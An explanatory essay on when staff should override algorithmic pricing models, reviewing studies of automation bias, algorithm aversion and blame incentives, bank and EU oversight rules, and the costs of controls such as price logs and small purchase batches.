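Overrides seem most likely to help when the person knows a specific fact that the model lacks, or when the model has little useful data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, an undated summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but made them worse when others pressured them or their incentives were wrong. Frequent small overrides are less promising, and so are those that apply one simple rule to every case, like the managers' uniform discounts at Zalando and the rush to clear stock at Zara.

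The evidence that overrides vary a lot in quality is fairly strong, because Zalando assigned products at random and its software could partly predict which overrides would lose money. The reasons some are better are less certain. The car-loan and hotel figures depend on mathematical models of how borrowers and managers behave, and in most of the other comparisons, managers may have intervened in cases that were already harder.

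Overrides can also affect later prices. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical paper in which Maxime Cohen and three colleagues point out that an algorithm learns from sales at the prices managers choose. If managers always discount slow-selling coats, the algorithm gets no data on how many would have sold at full price. A two-week experiment is unlikely to detect this.

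None of these studies involves a company that buys houses. A sensible override may be worth more to such a company than to a shop, because it also protects the company from adverse selection.

The studies also mostly cover ordinary days at companies whose models worked reasonably well. Suppose staff overrides cost a company $1 million in a normal year, but once in 20 years they prevent a loss of $100 million. The right to override is worth an average of $5 million a year and costs $1 million, yet the results of 19 out of 20 one-year studies would favour abolishing it. This argument works only if the staff recognise the disaster and have the authority to stop it. Zillow's analysts recognised the overpayment but could not stop it, and the underwriters before Andrew had the authority but their judgment was wrong.

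## Why staff give way: experiments and incentives

Employees who are allowed to reject a model's price often accept prices they doubt, and sometimes reject prices they should accept. Psychologists have looked for the reasons by giving people advice of known quality and counting how often they follow it. People in these experiments seldom risk more than a small bonus. An employee also has to consider what will happen to her if she overrides the model and is wrong, which depends mostly on her employer.

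### Pilots who trusted the computer and forecasters who didn't

In a 1999 study, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid responded far less often than those using only the instruments.

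Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. This is plausible, because someone who has learned to be suspicious can check a recommendation in front of her, but has nothing to check when an alarm is missing.

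Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing warning signs that had never appeared. If pricing staff misremember in the same way, they may sincerely give wrong explanations of why they accepted a bad price.

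Research on algorithm aversion has found that people can also trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies. Participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Staff may therefore accept a model more readily if they have a limited right to override it.

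These results probably differ partly because of whether people could see the mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the algorithm's mistakes before asking them to choose, whereas someone who misses a problem because no alarm sounded may never find out. A shop manager learns within days whether coats are selling at the model's price, but an analyst at an iBuyer may wait months to learn the same about a house.

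### Do people try less when the AI is better?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good at mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI. The rest used one of three AIs, and he told them its accuracy in advance. The table covers the last 32 applications, after the recruiters had practised.

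| AI support | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate spent much less time on each application than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and did no better. People often cite this as proof that good AI makes staff lazy. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking".

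The evidence is weaker than that. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the 75% AI slowed people down. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. The 75% group did better on a score that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate. He also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two AIs differently, saying for instance that the company had been "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other, so the wording may have affected people more than the AIs' accuracy did.

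Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson, that recruiters with good AI overrode it too often, even though they put in less effort than those with the weaker AI. Recruiters using the 85% accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but intervening lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

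In the theory of Athey and colleagues, an employee works less hard as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, as the theory predicts, but it also implies that recruiters with no AI should have worked hardest, and they didn't. The theory predicts a further drop in effort when the company gives the AI the final say. Recruiters always had the final say in Dell'Acqua's experiment, so it didn't test this prediction, which is still an inference.

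### Wrong answers that look better

In 2023, researchers working with Boston Consulting Group gave 373 of its consultants a business problem they had chosen because GPT-4, then the most capable language model available, tended to get it wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it.

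The groups of consultants with less accurate answers wrote more convincing reports. The average coherence score was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with AI, and 7.3 with AI and training materials. The groups took 38, 31 and 26 minutes respectively. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have trusted the third group most, although it was the least accurate.

Because the researchers picked a task that GPT-4 was bad at, the study can't show how often this happens. Other consultants at the firm used GPT-4 on 18 product-development tasks that suited it and finished more of the work, faster and to a higher standard. Current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023 and might well solve the problem on which it misled the consultants. But a consultant who can't tell which tasks the AI is bad at would have the same difficulty with a newer model on a harder task.

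Doctors were also vulnerable to wrong answers that seemed well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with links to its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

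In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. In 25 of these, the doctor judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, and dropped the right answer only twice. In the other 23, the doctor thought at least one source did support it, and dropped the right answer 15 times. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign persuasive citations at random, so the questions that had them may also have been harder. Still, the doctors were clearly checking the evidence rather than accepting every answer, and sources that seemed to support the AI often misled them.

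### What people learn about a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people's trust in an adviser that is always wrong depends on whether anyone tells them it is wrong. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, they measured how often participants adopted the answer the model argued for.

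When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21%. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which model they had.

The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, and in a trial run students did no better than guessing. An experienced analyst has more knowledge to check advice against. But she gets her feedback late, and if she accepts the model's price, she may never find out how her own would have done.

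Jones and colleagues also found that people trusted language models more than human advisers, 83% against 65% in one experiment, and that a good track record helped the models more than the humans. This is hard to reconcile with Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, in which participants preferred a human forecaster to a better algorithm. Attitudes may have changed since then. The advice also differed, because a language model can answer objections, and Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than the answer alone. Most pricing models of the kind Zillow used produce only a number, so the 2015 experiments may better describe how people react to them.

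### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

The average covers two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The table compares two examples from Vaccaro and colleagues with Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues. The counts in the doctors' study imply that its AI was right in 87.5% of cases.

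| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Screening job applicants (85% AI) | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | 88% | 83% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the right to override a good model is least useful to the people it outperforms most. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in medical trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone.

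These results weaken the case for keeping people in charge, though pricing differs from these tasks because staff can have information that the model lacks. An analyst who visits a house can find that it is damp, whereas someone identifying a bird looks at the same photograph as the AI.

It is less clear whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model worked best on questions from a law school admission test. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. That works out at about 73% accuracy overall, compared with 60% for the AI alone. People rated the explanations highly for clarity and trust, even though they missed more than half of the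 AI's errors.

### The blame threshold

An employee can be fairly sure that a model's price is wrong and still sensibly accept it. Suppose she puts the probability that the model is wrong at p. If she overrides it and is mistaken, she faces a penalty C, which could be a lost bonus, a worse reputation or an unpleasant meeting. If she accepts the price and her doubt was correct, the penalty is c.

The expected cost is therefore (1 − p)C if she overrides and pc if she accepts. She overrides only if (1 − p)C < pc, or equivalently p > C / (C + c). If a failed override costs her four times as much as a failed acceptance, she has to be more than 80% sure to override.

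If the two mistakes cost the company the same amount, it would want her to override the model whenever she is more than 50% sure. But she will never act on doubts between 50% and 80%, even though most of them are correct. Suppose she has 100 such doubts, of which 70 are right, and each mistake costs the company $10,000. If she acted on all of them, the company would save $700,000 and lose $300,000. She acts on none, so it misses a net gain of $400,000.

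An override also takes effort. If she must fill in a form or argue with somebody, and this adds a burden of k whether she is right or wrong, the threshold rises to (C + k) / (C + c).

| Cost to her of a failed override, compared with a failed acceptance | How sure she must be | How sure if the paperwork costs half as much as a failed acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 33% | 67% |
| The same | 50% | 75% |
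| Twice as much | 67% | 83% |
| Four times as much | 80% | 90% |
| Nine times as much | 90% | 95% |

If filling out the paperwork for an override is as bad for an employee as accepting a model's price that turns out to be wrong, she never overrides, whatever the other consequences are. A form can therefore stop most overrides even at a company that never punishes anyone for a bad one.

The same formula can also produce too little deference. In the first row, without paperwork, she overrides the model even when she thinks it is probably right. Insurance underwriters before Hurricane Andrew may have been in this position. One who lost business by following an unfamiliar computer model would probably have had to justify that choice more than one who priced from experience, as most of the industry did.

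C and c also depend on how likely anyone is to notice the mistake. Suppose the company penalises both mistakes equally, but a manager notices 80% of failed overrides and only 20% of failed acceptances. The expected penalty for a failed override is then four times that for a failed acceptance, and the threshold is again 80%. Overrides are easier to notice because they have the employee's name on them, while an accepted price looks like everybody else's. Tracking acceptance rates, as RealPage's advisers allegedly did, would widen this difference.

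The formula follows from its assumptions, but no one seems to have measured C and c for people who set prices. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have asked members of the public whom they would blame.

### How jurors treat a doctor who disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

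The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the difference comes from the AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding and jurors knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third sided with the patient.

The team's next experiment, with 282 people, suggests that jurors also care about the steps the radiologist took. About 75% found against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). A co-author, Grayson Baird, said radiologists have good reason to go along with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will be held against them.

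Fear of this blame doesn't always lead staff to defer to the AI, however. A radiologist who overrides the AI when it flags a scan risks missing a bleed, while one who overrides it when it clears a scan risks only an unnecessary follow-up, for which few patients would sue. Fear of blame should therefore make radiologists more willing to accept the AI's flags than its all-clears.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found a further limit in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They asked American and German adults, and German doctors, to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug, and whose patient was later harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it at 4.74. When it had recommended an unusual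 dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. The American results match those of an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which recruited 2,000 people in 2020.

People seem to blame a doctor most for rejecting an AI that agrees with normal practice. If managers think the same way, an analyst could fairly safely reject a price that looks odd beside recent sales, but would have more to fear from rejecting one that looks ordinary. Rejecting $400,000 for the damp house would therefore be risky, because the price looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't been inside. But this reasoning applies findings from hypothetical lawsuits to real workplaces, and a manager may know much more than a juror about how often the model fails.

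### When a recommendation becomes the normal choice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) includes this kind of blame in a mathematical model of a choice between a safe action and a risky one. For the radiologist, ordering a follow-up is safe and clearing the scan is risky. Her loss is a for an unnecessary follow-up and m for a missed bleed. She clears the scan only if the chance of a bleed is at most a / (a + m).

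If an algorithm has recommended the follow-up and she clears the scan anyway and misses a bleed, she suffers an extra loss, d, for having gone against the advice. The threshold falls to a / (a + m + d). The algorithm has changed her decision both by giving her information about the patient and by making a missed bleed worse for her.

The mock-jury results give a rough idea of the size of the second effect. Let m be 56, the percentage who sided with the patient when there was no AI, and let m + d be 75, the percentage when an AI had flagged the scan. If the penalty for an unnecessary follow-up is 5 on the same scale, she clears a scan without AI when the chance of a bleed is below 8.2%. If an AI has flagged the scan, she clears it only when the chance is below 6.3%. Patients whose chance of a bleed is between those two figures get a follow-up only because she fears the added blame. This range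 is narrow, so on these numbers jurors' attitudes alone would change few decisions. A company that penalises overrides heavily could have a much larger effect.

The extra penalty for overriding a model may come from outside, as when an override triggers an audit. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that it can also come from the decision-maker herself. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and they judge losses against a reference point, in this case the algorithm's recommendation. If the model recommends $400,000, an analyst who offers $370,000 and loses the house may feel that she threw away a good deal. She might not have felt this if she had never seen the model's figure.

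Someone in this position defers to the pricing model without believing it, so proving to her that it is wrong 10% of the time may not change what she does. McLaughlin and Spiess's model is theoretical, but they cite a study by Alex Albright, who found that recommendations affect how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. This is evidence that recommendations can influence experienced professionals, but it doesn't show whether pricing staff respond the same way, or whether they fear their managers or their own regret.

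### Being wrong alone

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) why failing alone may hurt a manager's reputation more than failing with others. In their theory, some managers are skilled and others are not, but nobody knows who is skilled, not even the managers themselves. Skilled managers tend to receive the same information, so they often make the same decisions and the same unlucky mistakes. Failing alone therefore makes a manager look unskilled, while a shared failure may be bad luck. To protect her reputation, a manager may copy an earlier decision even if her own information favors a different one.

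Suppose half of a company's analysts are skilled. A skilled analyst wrongly overrides the model on 2% of houses, and an unskilled one on 10%. Both accept a wrong price on 5%. After seeing a failed override, a manager should lower his estimate of the chance that the analyst is skilled from 50% to 17%. After a failed acceptance, the estimate stays at 50%. Accepting a wrong price therefore doesn't hurt the analyst's reputation (c is zero), so if she considers only her reputation, she has to be certain before she overrides.

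A successful override would improve an employee's reputation only if somebody noticed it. When she lowers an offer and the seller goes elsewhere, the company usually can't tell whether she prevented a loss or missed a good purchase.

Scharfstein and Stein wrote about people who copy other people. A company's pricing model could easily take the place of the first manager, especially if it has a good record, because disagreeing with a good model is some evidence of poor judgment. None of the cases or experiments described so far tested this directly. The fund managers of August 2007 had a related problem, since each could tell investors that similar funds had lost money too.

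### Pay that depends on volume

A bonus for each purchase also changes how sure an employee must be before overriding the model's price. Suppose an analyst earns $200 for each house the company buys, and half of owners accept the model's price. If she lowers the offer, only one in ten accepts, and her average bonus per offer falls by $80. If she raises it, nine in ten accept, and her average bonus rises by $80.

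If C is $400 and c is $100, she needs to be 80% sure without the bonus. When she wants to lower the price, the $80 works like the cost of paperwork and raises the threshold to 480 / 500, or 96%. When she wants to raise the price, it lowers the threshold to 320 / 500, or 64%. She receives the bonus at once, but any loss appears when the company resells the house.

A company that keeps a record of both the model's price and the employee's can check whether staff give way because of automation bias or because of how they are paid. Someone who trusts the model too much will accept its low prices as readily as its high ones, while someone paid by volume will often object to low prices and seldom to high ones. The second pattern could also come from optimism, which Fildes and colleagues gave as the reason planners raised sales forecasts too readily.

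The house-buying cases offer mostly indirect evidence that volume targets led staff to defer to pricing models. Zillow's managers wanted more purchases, but the one analyst whose assessment is on record was graded partly on accuracy. The purchase target seems to have affected the people who set the overlays more than the people who valued the houses.

### Who can show that the model is wrong

When an analyst complains about a model, the people who built it usually judge the complaint. She is arguing from a few houses against their results from thousands of sales. The builders may also have more influence with senior managers, who probably can't check the code.

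Suppose the model prices every house 3% too high, and its errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 5%. An analyst who has seen five of her houses resold finds that the model's prices were 3% too high on average. But an unbiased model would average at least 3% too high on five houses about one time in eleven, so the model team can reasonably tell her that she has been unlucky.

Now suppose 40 analysts each have five such houses. Across all 200, a sound model's average error would almost never exceed 1% in either direction, so an average of 3% is overwhelming evidence that the model is unsound. If the team answers the complaints one at a time, it can give every analyst a defensible reply and still be wrong about the model. This can happen without anyone being arrogant or dishonest, though it happens more easily if the team's reputation depends on the model.

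The evidence on how standing within a company affects whether staff give way comes from cases, not experiments. Zillow's machine-learning team reportedly rejected the analysts' complaints, and AXA Rosenberg's London team waited months for an answer from the people with access to the code. Both accounts fit the idea that model builders can outrank staff who have better information, but the AXA Rosenberg case also involved a deliberate cover-up. It is unclear how often field staff make complaints that turn out to be wrong, because those complaints leave few records.

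### Skills that staff stop using

Staff who accept the model's price every day also get less practice at setting their own. Dell'Acqua cites Matthew Beane's 2019 research on robotic surgery as evidence that handing over too much can erode people's skills. Dell'Acqua's own experiment is weak evidence of skill loss, because the recruiters worked for only about an hour and he did not test them without AI afterwards. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Collins quotes, nevertheless wrote that recruiters with good AI became "less skilled in their own judgment".

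*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence. It compares colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI before and after the centres introduced it for other examinations. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so AI may not have caused the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covers only months.

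No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for people who set prices. If the same thing happens to them, a company's records may hide it. In the earlier example, combining the estimates of an analyst with an 8% error and a model with a 5% error could reduce the error to 4.2%. If disuse raises her error to 12%, the best weight for her estimate falls from 28% to 15% and the combined error rises to 4.6%. A manager who then compares her with the model will conclude, correctly, that she should defer more often, but deferring more often gives her even less practice.

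The company would also lose some of its ability to train new staff. An analyst hired after the model arrived may never have priced a house without it, and the colleagues who could have taught her are out of practice or have left. She can still smell damp in a house but may not know how much to take off the price for it.

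## Procedures and rules meant to keep a human check on models

Staff who fear blame, or who have lost the habit of setting prices themselves, won't correct a model just because the rules allow it. American bank regulators tried to address this in 2011 by telling banks how to organise the people who check their models. European lawmakers have since made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. Companies can also use simpler controls, such as keeping a record of every price or buying only a few houses until they see the results. There is little evidence about which of these measures work.

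### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7) in 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical review of a model by people with the competence to find its faults, the independence to look for them honestly, and the standing to have the model changed. The Zillow analysts who knew the houses had no such standing. AXA Rosenberg's investment committee had it on paper but didn't know what it was approving.

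Under the guidance, people who neither built the model nor use it should check its design, data and code before the bank relies on it, and review it at least once a year afterwards. If they find serious faults, the bank should stop using the model or tightly limit its use until somebody fixes it. Only approved people should be able to alter the code, and the bank should log every change. The regulators also suggested testing whether reviewers have any influence by asking if the bank can point to models it changed because of them.

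The bank should then compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For forecasts that take a long time to check, it should add "early warning" measures that start soon after launch. It should also record why staff override the model and how those overrides turn out. If overrides are frequent or keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

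The regulators expected some of the criticism of a model to come from people other than its users. Users are less likely to question an error that works in their favour, and may think a model is safe because recent results look good. Zillow's managers saw such results in the spring of 2021, when homes bought before the overlays were reselling at a large profit.

The guidance never applied to Zillow, Opendoor, AXA Rosenberg or Two Sigma, because they are not banks. No one seems to have published a comparison of banks that followed it closely with banks that didn't. The case for it rests mostly on how well it describes past failures.

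### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and its requirements of expertise, independence and standing. But it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new text also drops the yearly review and the advice to track how overrides turn out. The loss of that advice is a pity, because a record of overrides is the best way to find out whether the staff or the model should have the final say.

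The definition of a model is also narrower, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If managers set a spreadsheet to add 7% to every valuation, the valuation model would fall under the guidance, but the 7% addition might not. Under its 2023 principles for banks, SS1/23, the Bank of England, by contrast, expects independent review of "post-model adjustments", a term that would cover a price overlay, and wants a named senior manager to be responsible for the whole system.

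SR 26-2 applies to machine-learning models but excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The OCC said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it planned to ask for information on how banks use these two kinds of AI. In November, following an executive order, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework recommends stricter control where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology. A simple program that can move money may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafting.

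Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two kinds of human supervision in the OCC's framework. A human "in the loop" approves each action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The framework sets no enforceable standards, so banks may choose either or neither.

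Six federal agencies issued a binding rule on American mortgage lenders' home-valuation models in 2024, and it took effect in October 2025. Lenders must have controls to ensure confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of the data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with anti-discrimination law, but they can decide how. The rule covers models that value a borrower's main home for a mortgage or for mortgage-backed securities. It does not cover models that companies use to price homes they buy with their own money.

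### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in the law. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

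This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Annex III includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not house offers or rents, so most pricing models in this field would probably fall outside Article 14.

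Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the law concentrates on companies that provide AI systems, although automation bias also depends on the setting in which people use them. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many files an analyst must clear and what happens to her bonus if she is wrong. If she needs to be 80% sure before an override is worth the risk to her, knowing about automation bias doesn't lower that threshold. Training people about automation bias was only partly effective in Skitka and colleagues' experiment.

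### Can a duty to check make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring people to oversee algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

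These procedures and rules all depend on people catching an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that people mostly can't. Police in London believed matches from a facial recognition system about three times as often as they should have. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, but this usually makes the decisions worse. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

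He also sees a contradiction in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. It defended the score's use in the case before it by saying the sentence would have been the same without it, but a court has no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence.

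Human checks do harm because people who would have objected to a faulty algorithm stop worrying once a human has the final say, and that human gets the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the officers. Landlords who used RealPage benefited similarly when a court considered their right to reject the rents the software recommended.

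Green argues convincingly against rules that merely require a person to be present, but he probably goes too far in doubting overrides in general. He himself cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People also do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green accepts that it is still unclear how much oversight can improve. In pricing, the car dealers' changes and the better half of Zalando's overrides raised profit.

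It can also make sense to ask a less accurate person to check a more accurate model. As the earlier example of the two estimates showed, the company can improve the model's prices by averaging them with hers. But oversight rules such as Article 14 usually let her overrule the model, so she can replace the better price with her own.

Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A company has no public to ask for approval, but it could still test its overseers as it tests its model. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, is quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* with a similar worry that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

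### Nine thousand houses before the first result

Suppose a company buys 100 houses a day at $400,000 each and resells each one 90 days later. It has just started to add 7%, or $28,000, to its analysts' prices, and the market is slowing. After repairs and selling costs, the company will lose $20,000 on every house. By the end of day 90, it has bought 9,000 houses without reselling any, and it will lose $180 million on them.

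The table shows when each control would give the company information it could act on. It assumes the company makes 100 purchases a day until then, except in the small batch.

| Control | First useful result | Houses bought by then | Eventual loss on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the logged prices with each other | Day 1 | 100 | $2 million |
| A $20 million limit on additions to analysts' prices | Day 8 | About 700 | $14 million |
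| Buying a batch of 500, then waiting | Day 91 | 500 | $10 million |
| Scoring the logged prices against resales | Day 91 | 9,100 | $182 million |
| Leaving a random 10% of offers to the analysts | About day 97 | 9,700 | $194 million |
| A $20 million limit on losses from resales | Day 100 | 10,000 | $200 million |

A log needs to include the model's price, the analyst's price, any overlay and the final offer, all recorded before anyone knows the result. On day 1 it would show that the company is paying $2.8 million more than its analysts would have. Managers could then ask for a reason while the sum is small, though the difference wouldn't show who is right. A jump in the share of owners who accept is another early warning. In the earlier example of adverse selection, a 7% overlay raised that share from 34% to 84%, which would be obvious within a day.

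Scoring has to wait for resales. If profits vary by about 8% from house to house, the average of the first 100 resales is accurate to within roughly 1.6 percentage points, so a 5% loss would be clear on day 91. The company could also use the log to estimate what it would have made at its analysts' prices, but the log wouldn't show which owners would have accepted those prices.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of feedback helps. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment could tell a good adviser from a bad one only if they learned the right answers. Zara's managers followed the model more after the company showed them their own past results, though nobody could establish whether this raised revenue.

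A random hold-out can separate the effect of the overlay from the effect of the market. The company makes about 3,570 offers a month to buy 3,000 houses, since 84% of owners accept. Suppose it sends a random tenth of those offers at the analyst's price. About 120 of these owners accept, instead of the 300 who would accept at the overlay's price. In the earlier example, the company paid 3.4% more than the houses were worth with the overlay and 0.3% more without it. That gap of 3.1 points would reach two standard errors after about a week of resales. A falling market would hurt both groups, so it couldn't explain the gap.

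This control means roughly 180 missed purchases a month, which is a loss only if the overlay was a good idea. It has the best evidence of the controls, because Zalando's two experiments did much the same thing in reverse by ignoring managers' overrides at random. Those experiments produced results within about two weeks, but a test on houses would probably take longer because houses sell more slowly than clothes. No home-buying company seems to have published such an experiment.

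Buying in small batches is the simplest way to limit the damage. If the company tries the new prices on 500 houses and buys no more at those prices until the houses begin to resell, it loses $10 million instead of $180 million if the prices are wrong. But if the prices are sound and would have earned $8,000 on each of the other 8,500 houses, waiting costs the company $68 million. Since waiting also avoids a possible loss of $170 million on those houses, it is worthwhile only if the chance that the prices are wrong is above about 29%. The company can reduce the cost of waiting by continuing to buy at its old prices, as long as it tracks the results of the two groups separately. Otherwise, profits on houses bought at the old prices may hide losses on those bought at the new ones, as they did at Zillow.

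Zara tested its clearance model in two countries before using it elsewhere, which is evidence that a pilot can detect a benefit. The test is weaker evidence that a pilot would prevent a large loss, because a company that buys a trial batch of houses in a rising market learns little about prices in a falling one.

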